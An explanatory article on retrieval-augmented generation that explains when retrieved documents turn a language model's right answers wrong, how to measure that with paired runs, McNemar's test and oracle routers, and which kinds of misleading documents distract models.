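# When Retrieved Documents Make a Language Model Less Accurate, and How to Decide Whether to Retrieve

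## How a language model answers with and without retrieved documents

A language model can answer a factual question from what it learned in training, or it can first read documents that a search system retrieves for the question and adds to the prompt. The second method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), often makes answers more accurate, but on some questions the documents cause the model to answer incorrectly when it would have been right without them.

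*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model answered correctly without retrieved documents and incorrectly with them. The question asks which famous corporate logo changed to a flat-colour sans-serif font in its first major change since 1999. With no documents in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered Google, which changed its logo in 2015. When an older system fetched documents for the same question, the same model answered Microsoft and described a 2012 redesign in a simple, flat grey font. Jeong and colleagues attribute the error to partly irrelevant text about Microsoft. Someone who saw only the second answer would have little reason to doubt it, because it names a specific company and date.

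### From question to answer

Developers split the documents into passages before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split the text of English Wikipedia as of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words each. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it.

The older kind of retriever matches keywords. BM25, the standard formula, gives a passage credit for each question word it contains, with more weight for rare words and a correction for the passage's length. It struggles where question and passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which a passage about the actor who played "the villain Sauron" would answer. Dense retrieval gets round this by turning text into vectors, or embeddings.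 One neural network encodes the question q, another encodes each passage p, and the similarity of the two is the dot product of their vectors:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Training raises this number for pairs in which the passage answers the question and lowers it for other pairs, so "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together.

The system keeps the k highest-ranked passages (the top-k), where k can be anything from 1 to 100. Both kinds of retriever often miss the answer. On real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found that the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25.

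Finally, the system puts the passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. Jeong and colleagues denote this as LLM(q, d), where q is the question and d is the retrieved passages. They use LLM(q) for the model answering without retrieval.

The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, whose version was more elaborate. They trained the question encoder and the answering model together. In one variant, the model scored an answer y to a question x separately for each passage z, and the system weighted each score by the probability the retriever gave that passage:

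p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-k passages z

A passage with a low retrieval probability therefore had little influence. Simpler systems paste the passages into the prompt of an off-the-shelf model, and no formula limits how much a poor passage affects the answer.

### Why retrieve at all

Rare facts are one reason to retrieve documents. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on questions about entities that ranged widely in popularity. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and GPT-3 only 19%, so added size improved accuracy very little. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a dense retriever beat GPT-3 without retrieval on those same questions.

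Facts also change after training ends. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders changed between December 2016 and December 2018, then asked one model who held them, using a Wikipedia index from each date. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Swapping the index updated the system without retraining. Because the index is plain text, people can also read and correct the passages behind an answer.

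Newer models can answer far more questions correctly without search, though still not all of them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 2025 models without search on difficult questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. With a search tool, on a separate set of questions, the three scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. Because the questions differ, the gap between the two scores does not measure how much search helps.

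### Parametric knowledge and knowledge conflicts

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights, with no documents in the prompt. The answer it gives this way is its direct answer. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines a model's parametric knowledge about a query as its direct answer, so this "knowledge" can be false.

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a retrieved document and the model's parametric knowledge. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created such conflicts by editing passages. In a passage saying that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, they replaced Germany with Taiwan, then asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany. Longpre and colleagues counted this as a failure because they wanted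 models to follow the text, which may be more recent than the training data. In the logo question, however, the model was wrong because it followed the text. A conflict does not show which side is right, so a rule that always favours one side will give wrong answers to some questions.

Researchers also use the term more broadly. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) includes contradictions among the retrieved documents, and inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge that appear when a question is reworded. A document can also mislead without contradicting anything. For example, an account of Microsoft's redesign can be true even when the right answer is Google.

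GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-3.5, has the same weakness. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a result in which the model's accuracy on tasks that call for parametric knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained highly plausible conflicting text.

### Single-hop and multi-hop questions

A single-hop question can be answered from one document, but a multi-hop question requires combining facts from several. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" To answer it, a reader must first work out that this person is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. The passage with the date may not mention Radiohead, so a single search on the original question can miss it. Some systems therefore search in several steps, using what they find in one step to form the next search.

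Seven question sets recur in this research. The first four are mainly single-hop.

- Natural Questions, the source of the logo question, consists of real Google searches whose answers annotators marked in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- SQuAD, from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, has over 100,000 questions that crdworkers wrote about a Wikipedia passage in front of them.
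- PopQA, from Mallen and colleagues, has 14,000 questions that templates generated from the Wikidata database, with monthly Wikipedia page views as a measure of each subject's popularity.
- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, most of which crowdworkers wrote to require two Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, has 192,606 template questions such as "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?"
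- MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joins single-hop questions into about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

How a question set was made affects how much retrieval helps on it. Many SQuAD questions make little sense without their passage, which puts direct answers at a disadvantage. They also tend to share the passage's wording, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect this is why BM25 beat their dense retriever on SQuAD. Natural Questions leans towards well-known subjects, which favours direct answers. Questions labelled multi-hop don't always need several steps. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 of their questions as mostly single-hop, and Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because models could often solve earlier multi-hop sets by shortcuts. Trivedi's team kept a question only if a strong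 model failed to answer its later steps without the results of the earlier ones.

### Scoring answers

Exact match gives credit only when the model's answer is the same as the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer):

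F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Google" and the model writes "Google LLC". The exact match score is 0. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several acceptable answers, *Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016), which describes an early system for SQuAD, uses the highest F1 among them.

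A more lenient score, which many papers call accuracy, counts an output as correct if it contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Google", this score accepts "Google LLC", but it also accepts the wrong answer "Microsoft, not Google".

The choice of metric can change whether retrieval appears to help. Jeong and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on 500 questions from each of the sets above except PopQA. One round of retrieval lowered average exact match from 35.8% to 34.7% and F1 from 48.6% to 47.0%, but raised the share of outputs containing the answer from 44.3% to 45.3%. These differences are too small to show much about whether retrieval helps.

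### Scoring a warning signal with AUROC

A system that retrieves only for some questions needs a signal to choose them, such as the model's uncertainty about its direct answer, the one it gives without retrieved documents. AUROC measures how well such a signal separates two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if the positive cases are questions with a wrong direct answer, AUROC is the chance that the model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen question it gets wrong than about a randomly chosen question it gets right.

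| Question | Uncertainty | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.4 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.2 | right |

There are four ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. A scores above both C and D, while B scores above D but below C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect signal would give 1.

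AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show where to set the threshold for retrieving. With a threshold of 0.5, the system retrieves for A and C but misses B. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds B, but the system still retrieves needlessly for C. Retrieval may also fail to correct a wrong direct answer, since the documents may lack the answer too. Final accuracy can therefore improve only slightly even when the AUROC for spotting wrong answers is high.

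### When a policy can decide

Adaptive retrieval is any policy that decides for each question whether or how much to retrieve. The component that makes this decision is called the router, and it can be a classifier, a threshold or the language model itself. The information available to the router depends on when it makes the decision.

A router that decides from the wording of the question alone uses the least compute, because a decision against retrieval saves the search and keeps the prompt short. Mallen and colleagues take this approach in a method also called Adaptive Retrieval, which skips the search when the subject of the question is popular enough.

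Waiting for the direct answer takes one run of the model, but it gives the router evidence about this model on this question, such as how much probability the model assigned to its own words or whether it repeats the same answer when asked again. The router still has no information about what a search would return.

If the system retrieves before it decides, it runs a search for every question. The router can then check whether the passages are relevant and, if it also has a direct answer, compare them with that answer. A router could have detected only at this stage that the documents for the logo question had led the model to name a different company.

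Adaptive-RAG, the method of Jeong and colleagues, uses only the question to choose among no retrieval, one retrieval step and several. Self-Route, from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), always retrieves. The model reads the retrieved passages and either answers or writes "unanswerable", in which case it reads the full text the passages came from. Self-Route can therefore avoid reading the full text, but it has no option to answer without documents.

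## Measuring how often retrieval turns right answers wrong

The difference between a model's average accuracy with and without documents gives only the net effect of retrieval, not how many right answers it turned wrong. If accuracy rises from 34% to 41%, retrieval may have corrected the answers to 7% of the questions and spoiled none, or corrected 30% and spoiled 23%. To tell these cases apart, researchers run every question with and without documents, keeping the model, scoring rule and settings the same, and compare the results question by question. Each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model answered it correctly in each run.

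| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without documents** | Both right | Hurt |
| **Wrong without documents** | Helped | Both wrong |

Accuracy without documents is the "both right" share plus the hurt share. Accuracy with documents is the "both right" share plus the helped share. Subtracting one from the other leaves

accuracy with documents − accuracy without = helped − hurt

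Both shares can be large while the difference between them is small.

### The four cells on PopQA

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues filled in these cells for GPT-3 on PopQA. They gave the model the Wikipedia paragraph that a dense retriever ranked highest and checked how often that paragraph contained the answer.

| Cell | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
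|---|---|---|
| Both right | 24% | 83% |
| Helped | 17% | 88% |
| Hurt | 10% | 14% |
| Both wrong | 49% | 11% |
| All questions | 100% | 42% |

GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly by itself and 41% after reading the paragraph. But reading the paragraph also made it get 29% of its originally correct answers wrong, which amounts to 10% of all the questions.

The last column suggests that most of the losses come from failed searches. Combining it with the shares gives GPT-3's accuracy in each situation. When the paragraph contained the answer, accuracy rose from about 51% without the paragraph to 84% with it. When the paragraph lacked the answer, accuracy fell from about 22% to 10%. These numbers are out of date, because GPT-3 is an old model and one paragraph is very little context, but the method works for any model.

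Small average changes also conceal large losses in newer work. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,198 questions in the style of professional finance exams, using systems that retrieve financial functions instead of encyclopaedia text. Retrieval corrected hundreds of wrong answers but also overturned many right ones, so the net gain was small or negative.

### Testing helped against hurt

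McNemar's test checks whether the difference between helped and hurt is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the questions where both runs gave the same result, since they contribute nothing to the difference. If retrieval made no difference overall, each remaining question would be equally likely to land in either cell, like a coin toss. With counts instead of percentages, the test statistic is

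(helped − hurt)² / (helped + hurt)

Values above 3.84 turn up less than 5% of the time by chance. With the PopQA shares and 1,000 questions, 170 helped and 100 hurt give 70² / 270 = 18.1, which is far above the threshold. With only 100 questions, the same shares give 17 and 10, and the statistic drops to 1.8. A researcher with the smaller sample could not rule out that retrieval made no difference. (When the two cells hold only a couple of dozen questions between them, an exact calculation of the coin-toss odds is safer than this formula.)

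The test measures only the net effect of retrieval. If retrieval turns 200 wrong answers right and 200 right answers wrong, the statistic is zero even though 400 answers changed. Reporting both counts beside the p-value makes these changes visible.

### The most a router can gain

An oracle router always picks the option that turns out right, so it fails only on questions where both options are wrong. Its accuracy is the sum of the "both right", helped and hurt shares. Always retrieving earns the first two of these, and never retrieving earns "both right" plus hurt. It follows that

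oracle router − always retrieving = hurt

oracle router − never retrieving = helped

On PopQA the oracle router would score 51%, 10 points above always retrieving and 17 above never retrieving. This is the highest score any router could get by choosing between those two recorded sets of answers.

It is worth measuring how often retrieval turns right answers wrong before building a router, because that share limits how much accuracy the router can add. If retrieval hurts 2% of questions, a perfect router adds two percentage points of accuracy to a system that always retrieves, and a real router will add less. Saving money may then be the better reason to skip searches. A perfect router would retrieve documents only for the questions that retrieval helps, which make up 17% of PopQA, because retrieval either changes nothing or does harm on the rest.

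Real gains can be very small. Lin and colleagues trained a gate that uses the question and the model's first response to decide whether to retrieve. On 5,088 questions not used in training, the gate retrieved for 404, and accuracy rose from 70.83% to 71.23%, a net gain of about 20 correct answers (p = 0.0446, just under the usual 0.05 threshold).

### When retrieving is worth the cost

A real router has to choose before it knows which answer will be right, so it has to work with chances. Let p₀ be the chance that the model answers a particular question correctly without documents, and p₁ the chance that it does so with them. Let V be how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C the cost of retrieving, in the same units. Retrieval raises the expected value of the answer by (p₁ − p₀) × V and costs C, so the router should retrieve when

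p₁ − p₀ > C / V

If a right answer is worth 10 cents more than a wrong one, and the search and longer prompt cost 0.2 cents, retrieval is worth the money when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points.

Many routers use only the model's confidence in its direct answer, which is an estimate of p₀. Four hypothetical questions show what this estimate leaves out.

| Question | p₀ | p₁ | Difference | Retrieve? |
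|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: obscure subject, and the collection covers it | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.50 | Yes |
| B: obscure subject, missing from the collection | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | No |
| C: familiar subject with a clear article | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 | Yes |
| D: familiar subject, but the search finds a namesake | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 | No |

A router that retrieves whenever confidence is below 0.5 fetches documents for A and B. The expected number of right answers is then 2.65 out of four, barely more than the 2.60 from always retrieving. A router that applies the full rule fetches documents for A and C, which raises the expected number to 2.85. The confidence-based router does worse, even though its confidence scores here are perfectly accurate, because it has no estimate of what the search will bring back.

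The search often fails on the same questions as the model. Based on the shares in the table above, the retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 63% of the PopQA questions GPT-3 could answer by itself, but only 31% of those it could not. Low confidence is a sign that the model needs help, but the search was also less likely to find the answer to those questions.

### How good the search has to be

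The chance p₁ depends largely on whether the documents contain the answer. If they do so with probability r, then

p₁ = r × (accuracy when the answer is there) + (1 − r) × (accuracy when it is not)

Setting p₁ equal to p₀ gives the value of r at which retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged, without counting the resources it uses. A model that answers more questions correctly without retrieval has a higher p₀, so the search must be better for retrieval to improve its accuracy.

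Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024) measured this break-even point in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They started with prompts that contained all the documents needed for the answer, then gradually replaced these with others that the search had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. This gave six levels of recall, the share of the needed documents in the prompt, from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest level at which each model did better with documents than without. The last three question sets are Python coding tasks, and their documents describe library functions.

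| Question set | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Natural Questions | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CoNaLa (code) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| DS1000 (code) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pandas-Numpy-Eval (code) | never | 1.0 | 0.6 |

On TriviaQA, which asks mostly about well-known people and events, retrieval improved both GPT models' accuracy only when every relevant document was present. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o mini scored 27.3% when none of the needed documents was present and 78.7% when all were. If accuracy rises linearly with recall between those two scores, a model that scored 55% without documents would need a recall of (55 − 27.3) / (78.7 − 27.3), or 0.54, to do as well with retrieval.

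These conditions favor retrieval, because real prompts contain more irrelevant text. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o mini with five extra distracting documents and the useful ones in random positions. Retrieval then lowered accuracy on TriviaQA even at full recall, when every needed document was in the prompt. The model scored 83.0%, compared with at least 84.9% without documents. That lower bound is inferred from the cleaner test, where retrieval at a recall of 0.8 scored 84.9% and did not beat the model without documents.

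Retrieval can turn right answers wrong even when the documents contain everything needed and nothing irrelevant has been added. Across the three question-answering sets, the models answered between 2.4% and 6.9% of questions correctly without documents but incorrectly with all the needed ones. For code, the share reached 12.6%. One question asks when the Indian Institute of Science received its current name. The document mentions both 1909, the correct year, and 1958, when the institute gained university status. The model answered 1909 without the document but changed its answer to 1958 when given it.

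### Small models lose more

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found much heavier losses in small models. The main experiment used four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters and 756 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Pandey first ran each model without documents, then labelled the questions it had answered correctly as known and the rest as unknown. The net effect of retrieval is

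net = (share unknown × gain on unknown) − (share known × loss on known)

The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, knew 18.5% of the answers by this definition. With dense retrieval it got 8.0% of the unknown questions right, but it lost 51.2% of the known ones:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points

The 6.5 and 9.5 are simply the helped and hurt shares. The three smaller models also lost accuracy overall, by 1.3 to 1.9 points.

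The search in this experiment missed the answer for most questions. To keep costs down, Pandey searched 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, and a system with a full index would do better. The paper reports that the top five passages contained the answer for 16.3% of questions, but its breakdown gives 28.2% for Natural Questions and 20.8% for HotpotQA, an average of 24.5%. The lower figure matches the average with PopQA included at 0%. Pandey tried PopQA but left it out because the search never found the answer.

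Pandey anticipated this problem and ran a second condition, "oracle retrieval", in which the first passage always contained the answer. (This is unrelated to an oracle router, which picks between answers.) The 7-billion-parameter model now got 14.6% of the unknown questions right and 41.6% of the known ones wrong. Across all questions, it gained 11.9 points and lost 7.7, a net gain of 4.2. Better retrieval turned the net loss into a gain, but the model still got many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without retrieval. A passage that contains the answer may mention it only in passing, and one passage is often not enough for a multi-hop question.

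The scoring also makes the losses look worse. Pandey used exact match, which penalises the full-sentence answers that models tend to give when they have documents. Giving credit for right answers inside longer sentences raises the 14.6% to about 21%. Another quarter of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures with the right passage were replies that the context did not settle the question. The prompt had told the model to answer from the context, so some of these refusals may come from that instruction. The prompt's wording does not explain the whole effect, though. In a pilot test of a 3-billion-parameter model, allowing the model to use its own knowledge raised exact match only from 12.0% to 12.5%, compared with 19.5% without documents.

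Pandey used McNemar's test separately on the known and unknown questions. Without retrieval, a model scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so retrieval can only lower the first score and raise the second. A significant loss on known questions shows that some right answers became wrong. Testing whether retrieval did harm on balance requires combining the two groups.

### A benchmark on which models look robust

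Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, reached a more reassuring result with 11 models and 1,891 questions. They used three measures:

- The no-degradation rate is how often the answer with documents scores at least as well as the direct answer.
- Size robustness is how often adding documents leaves the score no lower.
- Order robustness is how little the score changes when the same documents appear in a different order.

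All 11 models scored above 75% overall. The weakest results came from WixQA, a set of customer-support questions with long answers, where size robustness was about 0.47. Scoring may account for part of that. Long answers are usually graded on a scale, so a slight change in wording can count as a decline, which is less likely when a short answer is marked right or wrong. Despite the high robustness overall, Cao and colleagues found that oracle selection would have added 8 points in one comparison and 15 in another.

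Their result conflicts with Pandey's less than it seems to. When answers are either right or wrong, the no-degradation rate is 100% minus the hurt share, so questions that the model gets wrong both with and without retrieval count as not degraded, and a model that knew nothing would score 100%. Qwen2.5-7B lost half of its known answers in Pandey's experiment, but its no-degradation rate would be 90.5%. The smallest model lost all of the few answers it knew and would score 98.7%.

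Dividing the hurt questions by the number of correct direct answers gives a fairer comparison between models.

| Model and test | Hurt, share of all questions | Hurt, share of correct direct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, PopQA, top paragraph | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Pandey's dense retrieval | 9.5% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage with the answer | 7.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions, all needed documents | 3.7% | under 8% |

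The last row uses Zhao and colleagues' figures, with the direct accuracy inferred from their break-even level. They scored answers more leniently than Pandey did, so model size does not explain the whole gap between 42% and 8%. But the gap is wide enough that Pandey's losses are a poor guide to the losses of larger models.

### Some flips are chance

Pandey's "known" label is based on one correct run, and a model can be right once by luck. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 10 right, gets 20 right half the time and never gets the other 70 right. One run will label about 20 questions as known, 10 that the model reliably gets right and about 10 that it got right by luck. In a second run, also without documents, the model will get about 5 of the lucky 10 wrong. This would look like a loss of 25% of known answers, even though neither run used retrieval.

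Chance also adds to the helped cell. In the same example, about 5 of the 10 questions that were wrong by chance the first time come out right the second time. If the two runs are independent, a question falls in the helped cell with probability p₁ × (1 − p₀) and in the hurt cell with probability p₀ × (1 − p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of a right answer without and with retrieval. The first minus the second is p₁ − p₀, the question's expected gain from retrieval. Random flips therefore make both cells too large without biasing the average gain.

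Results can change between identical runs even with a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) used these settings for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites and still found that results flipped between runs, partly because the websites changed. The flips were most common on tasks where one option succeeded and the other failed. A router learns from those cases, so much of its training data may be noise.

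### Why noise inflates the ceiling

If a model has a 50% chance of answering every question correctly, with or without documents, retrieval doesn't help, and any router that chooses before seeing the answers will score 50% on average. But if a researcher records one run with documents and one without, about a quarter of the questions will be right both times, a quarter wrong both times, and half right only once. An oracle router working from those records scores about 75%, and it gains the extra 25 points only because it can see which run happened to be right.

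Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two ceilings. A router that commits to one option in advance can reach at most the larger of p₀ and p₁ on each question. The hindsight oracle, when the runs are independent, reaches

1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)

If the two options succeed independently, the excess is the chance that the better option fails multiplied by the chance that the other succeeds. With success rates of 90% and 60%, it is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percentage points. Without independence, the oracle for two options at 50% could score anywhere from 50%, if they always succeed together, to 100%, if one succeeds exactly when the other fails.

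Chen measured the excess for routers that choose among 11 language models, using 30 recorded responses per model and question. Assuming independence, Chen found an excess of 0.4 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), 3.5 on the harder MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions). These sizes may not carry over to retrieval, where the choice is between two prompts for one model. Chen's lower ceiling does not apply to a router that has both answers before choosing, since it may detect which one is wrong.

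The ceiling, or oracle score, can also vary by a few points when it is measured from a single recorded run. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), the oracle score for one pair of models ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which response the researchers kept for each question. The estimated gain from choosing the better model for each problem was only 0.58 points.

### Separating real headroom from luck

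The most direct remedy is to run each question several times with and without documents, use half of the runs to decide which option is better for that question, and score that choice on the other half. A lucky answer in the first half then doesn't count toward the score. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a check of this kind with 16 responses per question, eight for choosing and eight for scoring.

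*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) shows how much choosing and scoring on the same data can inflate an oracle's gain. Its oracle chose how many responses to sample for each problem before taking a majority vote, and it appeared to gain 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing and scoring on separate halves of the data lowered these gains by 2.2 and 2.6 points. A further check suggested that the full overstatement was 4 to 5 points, which would still leave most of the gain.

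A check that takes less compute needs only one extra run without documents. The share of questions that go from right to wrong between the two no-document runs estimates what share would count as hurt if retrieval had no effect. If 10% of questions are hurt with documents and 4% go from right to wrong without them, a substantial part of the apparent harm is ordinary variation between runs.

*Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?* (Ding, 2027) uses a shuffled control, which needs no repeated runs. Ding compared recommender systems' rankings based on a user's browsing history with rankings based on their latest search. An oracle picked whichever ranking placed the right item higher, and Ding computed the resulting gain. Ding then shuffled or replaced the search rankings, so that each history was paired with another user's search or a different search, and computed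 the gain again. After many rounds of shuffling or replacement, the real gain counted only if it was above 95% of the gains from these mismatched pairs.

On data from KuaiSAR, a set of search and recommendation logs, the oracle gained 0.037 on a ranking score that runs from 0 to 1. The shuffled threshold was 0.070, so mismatched searches could produce a larger apparent gain. On a second dataset, Qilin, the real gain exceeded its threshold by only 0.0005, and did not exceed it when text was scored another way. Routers trained on either dataset produced no gain on new cases.

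The equivalent control for retrieval keeps each question's result with documents and shuffles the results obtained without documents among the questions. In the coin-flip example, the hurt share is 25% both before and after shuffling, so the control correctly gives no evidence of headroom.

On real questions the shuffled control can be too strict. GPT-3 was right on 34% of PopQA questions without documents and wrong on 59% with them, so shuffling would produce a hurt share of about 0.34 × 0.59, or 20%. The real share was 10%. Shuffling creates extra disagreements because easy questions tend to be right both ways and hard ones wrong both ways, and it breaks that link. PopQA would fail the control, yet a simple rule that Mallen and colleagues based on the subject's popularity did better there than always retrieving. Passing the shuffled control is good evidence that the headroom for a router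 is real, but after a failure a researcher still needs repeated runs to find out whether it is.

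## Why a model gives up a correct answer for a misleading document

Fact-checking would catch a document with a wrong date, but not an accurate document about the wrong subject, such as the one about Microsoft in the logo question.

### Kinds of misleading document

Some passages are on the right topic but about the wrong thing. A search for Abraham Lincoln's date of birth might return a passage about his eldest son, born on August 1, 1843. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how easily passages without the answer distract a model. They showed the model one such passage and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

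DE = 1 − p(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

They then put a strongly distracting passage (DE above 0.8) in the prompt beside one that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, this lowered the accuracy of seven models by 5.9 to 11.5 points compared with the answer passage alone. Weakly distracting passages (DE below 0.2) lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Some of the strongly distracting passages came from a search, and others from a language model that the researchers had asked to write hedged or negated wrong answers.

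Better search does not remove this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that, among passages without the answer, the highest-ranked ones distracted models most. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the top results, made the wrong passages near the top even more distracting. A wrong passage ranks high because it closely resembles a right one, and that resemblance can also mislead the model that reads it.

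Some documents mislead a model because they were once correct but are now outdated. In *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 17 functions from five Python projects. Developers had changed the arguments of each function; chop_cells, for example, had gone from two arguments to three. The researchers asked two models to write code that calls these functions. When the prompt contained only the old version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote an outdated call in 15 of the 17 cases and GPT-4.1 mini in 13. Neither model wrote any outdated calls when the prompt contained only the current version.

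Without retrieved code, the models wrote no outdated calls either, but each got only 1 of the 17 right. So in this test the old code mostly replaced obvious failures with plausible calls to a version of the function that no longer exists, and spoiled few right answers. When the prompt held both versions, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini, whichever version came first. The sample is small and the prompt asked the models to use the retrieved code, so these counts show that the failure happens but not how common it is.

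A false document states a wrong answer outright. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each question came with a text asserting the misconception, and the model answered 15.0% correctly. Chen and colleagues did not run the same questions without the texts, so we don't know how many of the questions it got wrong the model would otherwise have answered correctly.

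A document can also be true but incomplete. A passage about the 1948 Olympics might mention that London was hosting the Games for the second time, and a model asked how often London has hosted them might answer "twice", missing 2012. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) gave GPT-4o Wikipedia passages with no planted errors. Of the questions it had answered correctly without them, it now got 37.8% wrong. Incomplete passages are one likely reason. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a comparison of commercial products, offers similar evidence. Apart from trap questions that exposed gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers in 3,000 and Gemini gave 70. Nearly all of these wrong answers came with retrieved sources, which typically did not settle the question.

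Irrelevant text may do harm merely by being in the prompt, but this is less certain. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* but is first given a passage about medieval poetry. It cites a study of six models in which irrelevant passages led the models to disregard their learned answers in over 60% of cases. But Amiraz and colleagues cite an experiment in which random passages did no damage, and their own weakly distracting passages did little. However, their prompts also contained a passage with the answer, which a model relying on memory doesn't have.

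### ClashEval: altering the answer by degrees

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou tested which false statements a model accepts. They had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from web pages in six domains: drug dosages, recent news, Olympic records, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. Each question came with an excerpt containing the right answer.

The researchers then changed the answer in the excerpt by varying amounts. They multiplied dosages, records and figures from the news by ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century in steps of 20. Names and places each had three altered versions. For example, "Bob Green" could become the similar "Rob Greene", the invented "Bilgorn Grevalle" or the comical "Blob Lawnface". Six models answered each question without the excerpt, and again with either the original excerpt or an altered one.

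The first three columns of figures below cover cases where the model's direct answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the document's wrong answer | Gave some other answer | Accepted a right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
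| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
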